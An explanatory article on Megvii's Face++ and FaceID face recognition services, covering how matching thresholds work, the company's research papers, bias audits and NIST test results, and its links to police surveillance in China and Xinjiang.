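# Face++ and Megvii: a cloud face recognition platform and its surveillance uses

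## How Face++ and FaceID work

Face++ is a face detection and recognition service from Megvii, a company in Beijing. Software developers use it through an API, which lets their programs send a photo over the internet and get back the position of each face, a score for how alike two faces are, or a list of similar faces from a stored collection. Megvii has sold the same technology in FaceID, an identity check for banking and payment apps (unrelated to Apple's Face ID), and in camera systems for the Chinese police. In October 2019 the United States put the company on its Entity List over surveillance in Xinjiang, which restricted exports of American technology to it.

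Yin Qi started Megvii with two college friends, according to a 2018 profile by Sun in *35 Innovators Under 35*. The company's own timeline, in *Leader and Practitioner in AI*, dates the founding to October 2011 and the launch of Face++ to October 2012. *Megvii gives a digital meaning to face-reading* (Fan, 2017) describes Face++ as China's first cloud-based face recognition platform. Face.com, an Israeli company, had already opened a free face recognition API in March 2010, and more than 10,000 developers were using it by February 2011. Facebook bought Face.com in June 2012, four months before Face++ launched. In 2017, Megvii relaunched its service as an "AI Open Platform", which added text and object recognition, according to Face++.

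### From a photo to a score

To compare a new photo of a customer with one on file, the software first finds the face. Face++'s *Face Detection* describes a call named Detect, which returns a box and a "face token" for every face in the image. The developer can pass this token to later calls in place of the picture. If the photo has more than five faces, Detect gives further detail only for the five largest.

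That detail includes a set of landmarks. Face++'s *Face Landmarks* lists points along the outline of the face and around the eyes, eyebrows, lips and nose. Face recognition systems generally use such points to align the face, by rotating, shifting and scaling it until the eyes and mouth sit in standard positions, so that they don't mistake someone with a tilted head for a different person.

A neural network then turns the aligned face into a face embedding, a list of numbers treated as a vector. Training places embeddings of the same person close together and those of different people further apart. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. With only two numbers per face, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) have a cosine of 0.96 and would count as similar,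 while (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, 0.8) have a cosine of 0.28. Real embeddings usually have a hundred or more numbers and are compared in the same way.

Developers send two images, or two face tokens, to a call named Compare and receive a confidence score between 0 and 100. *人脸识别(Java+ Face++实现)* (玉新行者, 2023), a Chinese programming tutorial, reproduces Megvii's documentation for the call. The service accepts files of up to 2 megabytes and needs a face at least 150 pixels wide. If a photo shows several people, it compares the largest face, and if it finds no face, it returns no score. In the documentation's sample response, the request took 473 milliseconds and the score was 96.46.

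To turn a score into a decision, someone must set a threshold, the score above which the system declares a match. Compare returns three suggested thresholds with each score. In the sample they are 65.3, 71.8 and 76.5, for error rates of one in 1,000, one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. Megvii advises developers not to treat two faces as the same person if the score is below the lowest threshold, and describes a match as very likely if the score is above the highest. It also warns that the thresholds can change between calls, so developers should never compare a new score with an old threshold.

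The thresholds have changed. The sample in the documentation dates from July 2016, according to the time stamp in its request number. Another developer's tutorial, *人脸识别(二)调用face++api实现人脸对比*, shows a live response from 31 December 2017 with thresholds of 62.327, 69.101 and 73.975. The pair of faces in that response scored 67.485, which would count as a match for an app that accepts one false match in 1,000 but not for one that accepts only one in 10,000.

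### What moving the threshold does

Verification, or 1:1 matching, compares two images to see whether they show the same person. The false positive rate, which Face++ calls the false acceptance rate, is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly declares a match. Megvii's three thresholds are based on this rate. The false rejection rate is the share of comparisons of the same person that the system fails to match. The true positive rate is the share of those comparisons that it does match, so a system that rejects 2% of genuine pairs has a true positive rate of 98%.

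In the example below, an imaginary bank tests the sample thresholds on 100,000 pairs of photos of different people and 1,000 pairs of the same person. The false matches are calculated from the documented error rates, but the false rejections are hypothetical.

| Threshold | False matches (of 100,000 pairs) | False rejections (of 1,000 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| 65.3 | 100 | 5 |
| 71.8 | 10 | 15 |
| 76.5 | 1 | 40 |

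Raising the threshold from the lowest setting to the highest eliminates 99 false matches but rejects 35 more genuine customers. That would be a poor trade-off for an app that sorts holiday photos, but probably a good one for a bank transfer. Face++ lets each business choose its threshold. It recommends testing thresholds on the business's own users and cameras, setting stricter ones for account recovery than for routine logins, and asking for a second photo or a manual review when a score is close to the threshold.

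Megvii's simpler advice for developers partly conflicts with its documentation. Face++'s *Face Comparing (1:1)* recommends a threshold of 80 or more for financial transactions and border control, 70 to 80 for app logins, and 60 to 70 for uses such as personalised content. The last range starts below 65.3, the score under which the documentation advises against assuming a match. The same page defines the score as the probability that two faces belong to one person. However, Face++ says in its guide to comparison scores that the number is specific to the model that produced it, so a 75 from one model may not carry the same risk as a 75 from another. The changing thresholds support the guide's explanation, since an error rate of one in 1,000 corresponded to 65.3 in one response and 62.3 in the other.

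### Searching a stored set of faces

Identification, or 1:N matching, searches a gallery of N stored faces for the person in an image. The user does not need to tell the system who they are. A developer first builds a gallery, which Megvii calls a FaceSet, and then sends a new face to the Search call, which returns the most similar stored faces in order. According to Face++'s *Face Search (1:N)*, the FaceSet holds data about each face and does not return the photos. Developers store the names themselves. In Face++'s tutorial *Face 101 How do I find the one with Face Search*, the programmer keeps a separate table that links each face token to a person's name and picture.

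Search is harder than verification because each query involves many comparisons, and each comparison could produce a false match. With a false positive rate f and a gallery of N people, the expected number of false matches per search is N × f. At a rate of one in 100,000, a company with a gallery of 1,000 employees would get a false match about once in every hundred searches. With a gallery of a million people, it would get about ten per search. An operator of a large gallery therefore needs a much stricter threshold, or staff who check the candidates.

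Face++ advertises galleries of more than a million faces and "up to 99% Top-10 accuracy". Top-10 accuracy normally means that the right person appears among the first ten candidates, which is a much weaker result than ranking that person first. The suggested thresholds for Search run from 0.7 to 0.9 on a scale of 0 to 1, so developers cannot reuse a threshold from Compare. Advertised uses include office attendance, visitor management, security surveillance, "blacklist alerting" and searches of public areas.

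The service can also describe a face without matching it to anyone. The Analyze call estimates attributes including age, gender, emotion, gaze direction, skin condition, beauty, head position and blur, according to Face++'s *Face Attributes*. Some apps need only the facial landmarks. The selfie app Meitu, for example, used Face++ to track facial features, Fan reported in January 2017.

### Renting the service, and who answers for it

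To build such a system alone, a developer would have to collect a very large number of face images, train a network on them and run the servers. With Face++, the developer only has to register an account and write a short program. In the 2017 tutorial, comparing two faces took one web request containing two password-like credentials and two face tokens. Face++ offers every API for free and sells plans with higher performance and technical support. Megvii also licenses software kits (SDKs) that match faces on a phone without a connection to its servers.

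Megvii's *Service Agreement for Developer* puts nearly all the responsibility on the developer. It describes Megvii as "a neutral platform service provider" that takes no part in developing or running its customers' products. The developer alone is liable for any dispute over those products and must compensate Megvii for losses. Megvii provides the service as is, with no guarantee that it suits any purpose, and may change or stop it without notice. Developers may use it only for civilian purposes and may not use it to infringe civil rights. They must also promise that they are not on a US sanctions list or entity list. Megvii itself was added to the US Entity List in October 2019.

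Megvii can fairly be called "neutral" in that it does not write the apps, but it reserves the right to choose its developers, inspect their security, demand proof of their users' consent, cut them off and compete with them. Before sending any photos, a developer must get each user's permission for Megvii to store the data and use it in internal research, including research to make its recognition more accurate.

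Megvii's own statements do not make clear how much data it keeps. Face++ tells customers that the comparison service retains no biometric data by default, but the contract allows it to store data in other cases, and a person whose photo passes through the API cannot tell which applies. Yin told Sun in 2018 that Megvii's products processed sensitive raw data on local devices and did not upload it to the cloud. This fits the phone software better than Compare, where uploading a photo is a normal way to make a request.

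The consent rule is also hard to apply to blacklist alerts, which Megvii advertises as a use of Search. The rule requires explicit consent from the person in the image. Someone logging in to a payment app can read a notice and agree to it, but a passer-by whose face a camera compares with a blacklist usually cannot.

### A FaceID check, step by step

Megvii launched FaceID in May 2015. It combines functions that Face++ offers developers separately into one procedure for "know your customer" checks, which banks and other firms use to establish who is opening an account. Megvii's customers for FaceID are these firms, whose users appear before the camera.

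A check usually starts with the user photographing their identity card. The software then reads the printed text and extracts the portrait, according to Megvii's privacy policy for the service, *FaceID个人信息与隐私保护政策* (2021). The next step is liveness detection, which checks that a living person is in front of the camera and not a photo, a screen or a mask. FaceID's *综合KYC验证(KYC验证/人脸比对)* describes a version in which the app tells the user to nod, shake their head or blink. Once the phone has registered the movements, it contacts FaceID's server, which runs a second liveness check.

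The server then compares the live face with a reference picture, either a photo the customer uploads, such as the portrait from the card, or one from reference data. A match with the card shows only that the person resembles its portrait, and a forger could print their own face on a card with someone else's name. An official record is much harder to tamper with. Biometric Update's *Chinese face recognition startup Megvii raises at least $100M* (December 2016) reported that Megvii's application used facial images from a Ministry of Public Security database, which came from the identity records of about 1.3 billion citizens.

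Finally, FaceID returns the result to the app and to the firm's server, and the firm decides whether to open the account or approve the payment. Under the 2021 policy, Megvii deletes or anonymises the original images as soon as possible after the check and keeps network logs for at least six months. Megvii asks users with questions about their data to contact the firm first.

Besides checks that ask for movement, such as nodding, Megvii's *FaceID Verification Solution* lists silent, video and voice methods, and FaceID's *Introduce Basic version* adds one that uses flashes of light. The silent check requires no movement and is quicker but less secure. Megvii's *Application Scenario*, an undated sales page, gives a detection rate of over 99% and a pass rate of over 97% for checks with movement, and rates of over 98% and over 99.5% for checks without it. If the detection rate measures fakes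 caught and the pass rate measures genuine users accepted, this is another case of the threshold trade-off, since the checks with movement stop more impostors but also reject more genuine users. FaceID's Chinese documentation puts the share of fake faces blocked at over 99.9%. These are all the company's own figures, and they depend heavily on which fakes the testers tried.

### Users and scale

The best-known early customer was Ant Financial, the payment affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba. Fan reported that it developed Smile to Pay, a way of paying by face scan, with Face++ in 2015, and that by January 2017 its payment app Alipay relied on Megvii's technology for logging in. In December 2016 a system for opening bank accounts by face scan was still in development and awaiting regulatory approval, according to Biometric Update. A month later Fan wrote that major banks were working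 with Megvii on opening accounts online. By 2018 banking apps used Face++ to confirm their users' identities, and the platform had users in over 220 countries and regions, according to Sun.

Most of the volume figures come from Megvii, which published them when it applied to list its shares in Hong Kong in August 2019. FaceID was the company's first product to bring in revenue, and its customers rose from 128 in 2017 to 1,044 in 2018, as AVCJ's *PE-backed Chinese AI player Megvii files for HK IPO* reported. In the first half of 2019, the company processed about 2.4 million identity checks a day on average for more than 1,100 corporate customers, or some 2,200 per customer, according to Dai, in *China facial recognition unicorn Megvii pledges to guard against weaponisation of AI*. A consultancy estimated that Megvii had 60% of the Chinese market for cloud-based face recognition and identity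 checks, according to Yicai Global's *Megvii Files for USD1 Billion Hong Kong IPO*. For Face++ as a whole, an undated page from Face++ mentions only "thousands of users".

At this volume, small error rates affect many people. If all of those 2.4 million daily checks had used the movement test and 3% of genuine users had failed it, the test would have wrongly refused 72,000 attempts a day, though most of those users would try again.

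### How the checks fail

Most wrongful refusals have ordinary causes. Face++ lists blur, backlight, heavy makeup, glasses, an old reference photo and the small, compressed portrait on an identity document. A poor reference photo can spoil the comparison even when the live image is sharp, so the company recommends asking for a new photo before suspecting fraud.

Face checks can wrongly accept a twin or lookalike by chance, but banks worry more about deliberate attacks. Attackers have tried holding up a printed photo, replaying a video of the victim, wearing a mask or using software that puts the victim's face over their own. A good imitation may get a high comparison score because it resembles the right person, so Face++ advises firms never to let a high score override a failed liveness test.

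In an injection attack, the attacker tampers with the phone or the app to replace the camera's picture with a prepared video. Megvii sells a separate product against this, and FaceID's *Introduce Premium version* describes its defences as camera signatures and checks for suspicious devices. The company also says it can update its liveness model daily, which is sensible because attackers keep changing their methods.

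### China's 2025 rules

China's Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications have governed identity checks of this kind since 1 June 2025. The Cyberspace Administration of China and the Ministry of Public Security issued them that March. A firm may not make face recognition the only way to verify someone if another method would serve the same purpose, unless other national rules provide otherwise. It must offer a reasonable and convenient alternative to anyone who refuses, and may not mislead or pressure people into a face scan. Firms must also assess the effect on personal data beforehand, and register with the authorities once they store the facial data of 100,000 people.

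Under the measures, firms must keep facial data on the recognition device and may not send it over the internet unless a law or regulation provides otherwise or the person has given separate consent. A bank that uses a service like FaceID, which sends facial data from the phone to a server, therefore generally needs the customer's consent specifically for that transfer; accepting the app's general terms is not enough. The measures exempt the processing of facial data for research and algorithm training, but China's general law on personal information still applies.

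## How the system was trained and how accurate it was

Megvii described its face recognition system in two research papers, from March 2014 and January 2015. In both, it reported a very high score on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), then the standard test in the field, and a much lower score on photos more like those its customers would use. Outside researchers and the US government later tested the company's software.

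### The LFW test

Researchers at the University of Massachusetts released LFW in 2007. It is a collection of more than 13,000 photographs from the web, many of celebrities. The standard test uses 6,000 pairs of photos, half showing the same person and half showing two different people, so random guessing would score about 50%.

The first serious attempt scored 72%. *Leveraging Billions of Faces to Overcome Performance Barriers in Unconstrained Face Recognition* (Taigman and Wolf, 2011) reported 91.3% for Face.com, the Israeli company whose API preceded Face++. Face.com still got about 520 answers wrong. Its software built a 3D model of the head from a single photo, turned it to face the camera and corrected the lighting. The company also had an unusual amount of data, since its users and developers had indexed almost 31 billion face images.

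Taigman and Wolf also reported that Face.com's software recognised just over 55% of the matching pairs when the threshold was high enough to rule out every false match in the test. They compared their work with earlier research, including two papers Yin Qi had co-written before starting Megvii.

### Training on pairs of faces

Older systems described a face with measurements that engineers had designed by hand. One common method, local binary patterns, compares each pixel with its neighbours. *Learning Deep Face Representation* (Fan, Cao and colleagues, 2014), a paper from Megvii, describes Pyramid CNN, a neural network that learns its own measurements from examples. It is a convolutional neural network (CNN), which slides small filters across an image.

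Each training example is a pair of photos with a label that says whether they show the same person. The network turns both photos into embeddings, and a loss function then measures how badly it did. Training adjusts the network's weights to make this loss smaller. The loss is:

L = Σ log(1 + exp(δ × D)), where D = α × d − β

Here d is the distance between the two embeddings, and δ is +1 for photos of the same person and −1 for photos of different people. The network learns α and β during training, and Σ adds up the losses of all pairs. The loss increases as embeddings of the same person get further apart or embeddings of different people get closer together.

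Suppose α is 1 and β is 2. For two photos of the same person, the loss rises from about 0.31 at a distance of 1 to 2.13 at a distance of 4. For photos of two different people, it falls from 1.31 to 0.13 over the same distances.

Deep networks took a long time to train, so Fan and colleagues trained theirs one layer at a time. They started with a small network that took only part of the face as input. Once it was trained to tell people apart, they froze its first layer and passed all the training images through it, which filtered and shrank them. They then trained a second small network on the shrunken images, froze its first layer, and repeated the process for higher layers. The final network was deep, but they trained only a small part at a time. In a test with three levels, this method was significantly more accurate than training one large network for the same amount of time.

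A basic version represented each face with only eight numbers and scored 85.8% on LFW. For their best result, the team built several pyramids around different facial landmarks and joined the outputs into one long embedding. This version scored 97.3%, with 164 errors. Three of the errors were due to wrong labels in LFW and three to the face detector. Many of the rest involved ageing or partly hidden faces, and the team thought people would find them difficult too.

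### Photos from a social network

LFW accuracy weights false matches and false rejections equally. Fan and colleagues argued that this is the wrong measure for controlling access to a building or an account, where an attacker can keep trying until a false match lets them in. They proposed using at least a million pairs of different people to set the threshold so that the false positive rate is one in 1,000, and then measuring the true positive rate.

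The researchers tested Pyramid CNN on 48,927 faces from a social network. It recognised 84% of matching pairs at a false positive rate of one in ten, 66% at one in 100 and 44% at one in 1,000. The researchers considered one in 1,000 strict enough for most non-critical uses, but wrote that access control still needed considerable work.

Local binary patterns recognised 32% of matching pairs at the strictest setting, 12 points fewer than Pyramid CNN. A system based on these patterns had scored 96.3% on LFW, only one point below Pyramid CNN, because LFW had become too easy to show the full difference between them.

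### Training on celebrities

Ten months later Megvii had a simpler system with a better score. For *Naive-Deep Face Recognition*, Zhou, Cao and Yin (2015) collected 5 million labelled photos of about 20,000 people, mostly celebrities, from the web. They removed everyone who also appeared in LFW, so that the network would not be tested on people it had been trained on.

The team then trained a plain ten-layer network to name the person in each photo. Its last layer gave a probability for every person in the training set. After training, the team removed this layer and used the output of the layer before it as the face embedding. To tell thousands of celebrities apart, a network has to learn features that differ between people but stay much the same across photos of one person. These features can also distinguish people it has never seen. The system compared two faces by the straight-line distance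 between their embeddings.

The paper is mostly about training data. Zhou and colleagues wanted to know how much of the field's progress came from larger training sets, which had grown from about 10,000 examples in 2010 to 4 million images in 2014, when Facebook published its DeepFace system. They trained the same network on random groups of 4,000 to 16,000 people from their collection, and its LFW accuracy rose steadily with the number of people.

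When the researchers added people in order of how many photos each had, starting with the most photographed, accuracy peaked at 10,000 people and then fell slightly. Web collections contain a few stars with many pictures and many people with only a few, and those few pictures apparently gave the network too little to learn from. The random groups did not show this decline because each larger group also contained more of the well-photographed people.

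Zhou and colleagues also tried four refinements from earlier papers and found that they added little with so much training data. One was an extra training signal from pairs of faces, similar to the signal Pyramid CNN relied on. The paper gives no figures for these trials, so the size of the gains is unclear.

For the final system, the team trained networks on four regions of the face, using the 10,000 people with the most photos, and combined the results. It scored 99.50% on LFW, the best result at the time, with 30 errors in 6,000 pairs. Most of the errors involved unusual poses, heavy make-up, glasses or hidden features. One pair included a photo of Nicole Kidman in her role as Virginia Woolf. The team estimated that no system could reasonably get above about 99.7%, so LFW could show very little further improvement.

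### The Chinese ID test

Zhou and colleagues then tested the same system in an imitation of a real identity check. They collected photos of Chinese people offline and set the threshold to give a false positive rate of one in 100,000. The true positive rate was 66%, so a bank using this setting would have refused about 34 of every 100 genuine customers. The researchers wrote that this did not meet the application's requirements.

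They also showed the failed cases to people, who solved 90% of them on average. If nearly all of the failures were wrongful refusals, as is likely at such a strict threshold, human checkers would have accepted about 31 of those 34 customers. The 90% figure does not measure people's overall accuracy, because they saw only the pairs that the software got wrong and might have failed on others that it got right.

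Much of the gap between 99.50% and 66% probably comes from the threshold. An LFW score is the share of all pairs that the system gets right at a threshold that balances false matches against missed matches. LFW has only 3,000 pairs of different people, so it is too small to measure accuracy at a false positive rate of one in 100,000. In the 2014 social network results, a stricter threshold that lowered the false positive rate from one in ten to one in 1,000 cut the true positive rate almost in half on the same photos.

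The training photos also differed from those used in identity checks, which often compare a recent picture with one taken years earlier. Zhou and colleagues found that ageing caused many of the failures, and their training photos showed little of it. They described the celebrities in those photos as "smiling, make-up, young, and beautiful", unlike most people photographed by a bank's camera.

LFW had a similar bias. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) cite an estimate that 77.5% of its faces were male and 83.5% were white. They doubt that high scores on LFW, such as DeepFace's 97.35%, would hold for groups it barely represented. The same doubt applies to a system for Chinese customers.

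The 2015 paper does not separate these causes or give the number of photos in the Chinese test. It describes a research system from January 2015, and Megvii may have improved the software before launching FaceID four months later.

### The Gender Shades audit

Buolamwini and Gebru tested Face++ on gender classification rather than face recognition. This function labels a face as male or female without comparing it with any other face, so a high error rate does not mean that the service confuses one person with another.

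The researchers gathered official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type on a six-point scale, and the researchers grouped the three lightest types as lighter and the three darkest as darker. In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through the services of Face++, Microsoft and IBM. The table shows each service's error rate.

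| Group | Face++ | Microsoft | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 34.5% | 20.8% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 0.7% | 6.0% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 6.0% | 1.7% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Face++ got the gender wrong in 10% of all the portraits. It classified about a third of the darker-skinned women as men, but hardly ever classified a man of any skin type as a woman.

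Photo quality could have explained some of the difference in error rates, since the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at South Africa, whose portraits were consistent and included people of many skin types. Face++ was wrong for 36.0% of the darker-skinned South African women and for none of the lighter-skinned South Africans. This makes photo quality an unlikely explanation, although only 91 of the South African politicians were lighter-skinned.

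"Gender Shades" included Face++ partly because earlier research had found that face recognition systems from Asian and Western countries tended to do better on their own populations. Its test photos included no members of Asian parliaments, so the audit could not show how well Face++ did on Chinese faces.

The companies received the results in December 2017, and all three had released new versions by the following summer. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). Face++'s error rate had fallen by 30.4 percentage points to about 4% for darker-skinned women, and to under 2% overall. The gap between the groups with its highest and lowest error rates had shrunk from 33.7 points to 3.6.

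This was a large improvement in little more than a year, and public criticism probably contributed to it. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, still misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women in August 2018. They may have been improving too, but there are no 2017 results on these portraits to compare. The second test also used the same portraits as the first. The auditors had not released the set, but their paper gave enough detail for a company to rebuild it and tune its software to those faces.

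Improving gender classification does not necessarily make face recognition fairer. A 2019 study of 189 face recognition algorithms by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found that false positives in 1:1 matching were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white faces, depending on the algorithm.

### Megvii in the NIST tests

NIST has tested recognition software from companies around the world for years. Developers submit their algorithms, and NIST runs them on its own computers. It calls the false positive rate the "false match rate", and reports the share of same-person pairs that each algorithm fails to match.

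In June 2018, Megvii came fifth in the 1:1 test on visa photos and mugshots in NIST's Face Recognition Vendor Test, behind first-placed Yitu, another Chinese company, according to Biometric Update's *YITU takes top spot on NIST Facial Recognition Vendor Test leaderboard*. A year later, *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) reported results for 131 algorithms, including two from Megvii. The newer of the two, from October 2018, had the following results.

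| Photos | False match rate | Genuine pairs Megvii missed | Megvii's rank | Lowest share missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa photos | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.45% | 25 | 0.26% |
| Mugshots | 1 in 100,000 | 2.25% | 71 | 0.36% |
| Unposed photos of adults | 1 in 10,000 | 6.92% | 81 | 2.71% |
| Images from child exploitation cases | 1 in 100 | 30.1% | 1 | 30.1% |

At the same false positive rate, Megvii's research system missed 34% of genuine pairs in the 2015 Chinese ID test, about 15 times the share its 2018 entry missed in the mugshot test. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because the mugshots showed Americans and police had taken them under fairly controlled conditions. Other features of the mugshot test made it harder. The photos spanned 17 years, so many people had aged between pictures, and NIST compared only people of the same sex, which makes false matches more likely.

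By July 2019 Megvii had fallen from fifth place to 71st in NIST's mugshot test. Its algorithm failed to match about six times as many pairs of photos of the same person as the best one, from VisionLabs. Megvii's entry was nine months old by then, many competitors had submitted newer ones, and NIST had switched to a different set of mugshots earlier that year, so the fall does not mean that Megvii's software had got worse.

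Megvii's first place was in the hardest category, which uses images of children from real investigations. The children range from infancy to late adolescence and appear at any angle, often with part of the face hidden. Only about 60 of the algorithms had results for these images. Even the best one missed almost a third of the pairs of images that showed the same child, at a false match rate a thousand times higher than the one used for mugshots.

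The 2018 entry, which stored 4,100 bytes for each face, was also slow at comparing them. It took about 50 millionths of a second per pair, and only a handful of the other entries were slower. At that speed, one processor core would need about 50 seconds to compare a photo with a million stored faces. This matters little when a bank compares two photos, but a police search would need faster software or many more processors.

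Megvii kept submitting algorithms after the United States sanctioned it in October 2019. In July 2023 a new algorithm placed the company among the 22 most accurate vendors in the 1:N test, as Biometric Update's *Newer algorithms join incumbent facial recognition developers among accuracy leaders* reported. In March 2024 it was near the top of the 1:1 test, according to ID Tech's *Megvii, Middle Eastern Firms Crowd Top Rankings in NIST’s Latest FRTE Report* (2024).

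### The best results since then

Megvii's papers tested whether two photos showed the same person, using 6,000 pairs of celebrity photos. Searching a large gallery for a face is much harder. In February 2023 an algorithm from the French company Idemia reached 99.88% accuracy in a NIST mugshot test with 12 million faces, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. That is about 12 errors in 10,000 searches.

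The leading algorithms have improved further. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that its newest algorithm had come first in all of NIST's 1:N mugshot tests, including the one with 12 million people. It made over 40% fewer errors than the company's 2025 entry when comparing border-crossing photos with visa photos.

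## Police use and the evidence on Xinjiang

Identifying people with street cameras is harder than a mugshot search, in which an investigator has one photo and wants a name. It is harder because the software has to check everyone who walks past, and the police are looking for very few of them.

### Matching a crowd against a watchlist

The police build a watchlist, a gallery of face embeddings linked to names. Software finds the faces in a camera's video and follows each one from frame to frame until it has a sharp image. It searches the watchlist for that face and sends an alert if the best match scores above a set threshold. The alert usually includes both pictures, the place and the time, so an officer can judge whether the pictures show the same person before stopping anyone.

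Suppose that 100,000 people who are not on the list walk past the cameras in a day, and that the list has 10,000 faces. The software makes a billion comparisons. At a false positive rate of one in 100,000, it produces about 10,000 false matches. A few people match more than one listed face, so the number of people affected is slightly lower. If the errors are independent, the chance that a passer-by sets off at least one false match is:

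1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000 ≈ 0.095

The system would therefore wrongly flag about 9,500 people. If 20 listed people also walked past and the software recognised 18 of them, only about one flagged person in 530 would be on the list. The number of false alarms depends heavily on the threshold.

| False positive rate per comparison | People wrongly flagged (of 100,000) |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 63,200 |
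| 1 in 100,000 | 9,500 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000,000 | 10 |

NIST tested Megvii's 2018 algorithm on unposed photos at the rate in the first row, and the algorithm missed 7% of genuine pairs. It would miss more at the stricter rates in the other rows.

In practice, errors are not independent. Someone who closely resembles a listed person may set off an alarm every day on the way to work. Software also mistakes people of the same sex, age and ethnic group for one another more often than people picked at random, so a watchlist drawn mostly from one ethnic group would produce more false alarms in a neighbourhood where that group lives.

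### Police customers and the 2019 prospectus

Megvii's revenue rose from 67.8 million yuan in 2016 to 313.2 million in 2017 and 1,426.9 million in 2018, according to the prospectus it filed in August 2019, as Zhou reported in *MEGVII Files Prospectus at Hong Kong Stock Exchange* (2019). Sales from City IoT, Megvii's business in public safety, traffic and building management systems, rose 270% to 694.8 million yuan in the first half of 2019, according to Taipei Times (2019). They made up 73% of revenue, while customers outside mainland China provided only 4.9%, according to The Irish Times' *Megvii Tech eyes Hong Kong IPO valued at $1bn*. Megvii had customers in 112 cities, 38% of the national total.

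Megvii later revised its 2018 revenue downward. In its draft prospectus for a Shanghai listing, *首次公开发行存托凭证并在科创板上市招股说明书* (2021), Megvii reports 2018 research spending of 606 million yuan, or 70.94% of revenue, which implies revenue of about 854 million yuan. The Shanghai exchange asked the company to justify treating the revision as a change of accounting policy, according to Megvii's *审核中心意见落实函回复* (2021). The lower figure is still more than 12 times the 2016 revenue in the Hong Kong filing, though the two may follow different accounting rules.

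The police share of revenue was probably well below 73%, because City IoT also includes systems for traffic and buildings. Megvii's sales page *Smart City* advertises products for city management, traffic and Covid-19 control.

*Smart Surveillance Startup Applies for Hong Kong IPO* (Zhao, 2019) reported that Megvii and its rivals SenseTime, Yitu and CloudWalk had equipped Chinese police departments with surveillance technology. Three days later, Caixin's *Risks Mount for Chinese AI Firm as It Heads for IPO* (2019) quoted an unnamed industry expert who knew of no evidence that Megvii had worked directly with public security bodies. The expert said Megvii usually sold to integrators, which act as go-betweens for technology suppliers and customers such as government agencies. Both accounts can be true, because police can use Megvii's software without buying it from Megvii directly, which also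 makes its police sales hard to trace.

In the 2019 prospectus, Megvii warned investors that its measures against misuse might not always work. It also listed Emmanuel Lagarrigue, the chief innovation officer of Schneider Electric, as a member of its AI ethics committee. Lagarrigue denied ever joining, according to *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms* (2020) by IPVM, a US research and media organisation that covers surveillance. He told IPVM that Megvii had approached him in mid-2019 and that he had declined later that year.

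### What police contracts do for commercial products

A police contract can bring a company data as well as money. Face recognition firms need many pictures of the same people from different angles, and street cameras collect them. Megvii's 2015 research system, trained on celebrity photos, did much worse on ordinary Chinese faces.

Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, studied whether such data helps firms develop software for commercial customers such as shops. They identified 7,837 Chinese face recognition firms and matched them to a database of almost 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They counted each firm's new products using the official register of software releases. To check the register, they looked for the 103 releases listed in Megvii's prospectus and found all of them.

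The economists could not see what data each contract provided, so they estimated it from the number of high-resolution cameras per resident that the local government had bought. They called a contract "data-rich" if the police force was in a prefecture (an administrative area below a province) with above-median camera density at the time.

Comparing firms with and without police contracts would be misleading, because the police may choose firms that were already growing faster. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared firms whose first police contract was data-rich with firms whose first police contract was not, before and after they received it:

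y = Σ β₁(T × Data) + Σ β₂T + α + γ + ε

y is the total number of commercial products a firm has released by a given half-year. T marks the number of half-years before or after the first contract, and Data is 1 for a data-rich contract and 0 otherwise. α removes changes that affect all firms in the same period, γ removes fixed differences between firms, and ε is the remaining error. The β₂ values measure how y changes after an ordinary police contract, and the β₁ values measure the extra effect of a data-rich one.

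Three years after an ordinary contract, firms had released about 5.8 more commercial products than in the half-year before it, net of the general trend. Firms with data-rich contracts had released a further 1.9, equal to 20.2% of the average number before the contract. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.8 to 2.9. Data-rich contracts also led to 2.9 extra products for government customers, so the commercial products did not come at the expense of government work.

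The two groups of firms had similar trends before their contracts, which supports the view that the contracts caused the difference. The result also held when the economists left out contracts with Beijing and Shanghai, left out firms working for governments in their home province, or adjusted for contract value and local income.

The weakest part of the study is its measure of data, because a city with many cameras does not necessarily share the video with its software supplier. The neural network that sorted products by type of customer was only 72% accurate, and counting products does not measure their quality or sales. The result is an average over hundreds of firms, so it cannot show how much police data helped Megvii.

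A second study, *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), found that police bought more face recognition technology after local unrest. Growing or declining cities might have both more protests and more police spending, so the study also used local weather to predict unrest, and got similar results. Where police had already bought more of the technology, weather that usually encourages protest led to less unrest than elsewhere.

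The suppliers benefited too. Two years after their first police contract in an area with above-median unrest, firms had released about ten more products, a 48.6% increase, including some for commercial customers. They were also about three times as likely to start exporting. The researchers caution that AI is not the main reason for China's political stability, and that repression is not the main source of its AI innovation.

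### The police app in Xinjiang

Xinjiang, in northwest China, has about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* cites estimates that the authorities were holding up to a million of them in "political education" camps. The police there use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), a system that collects data on residents and flags people for investigation. Its sources include checkpoints, phones, petrol stations and cameras, some with face recognition. Many of its rules seem simple, such as flagging a car if the person buying petrol for it is not the registered owner.

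The system can recognise people at checkpoints by their face, identity card or phone. It then tells officers to collect information from the person, hold them for questioning or arrest them immediately. A man whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim set off an alarm when he entered a shopping mall shortly after his release from detention. Officers told him they updated the watchlist every day and that he should stay away from public places. His case shows that even a correct match can do serious harm if the police put people on a watchlist without good reason.

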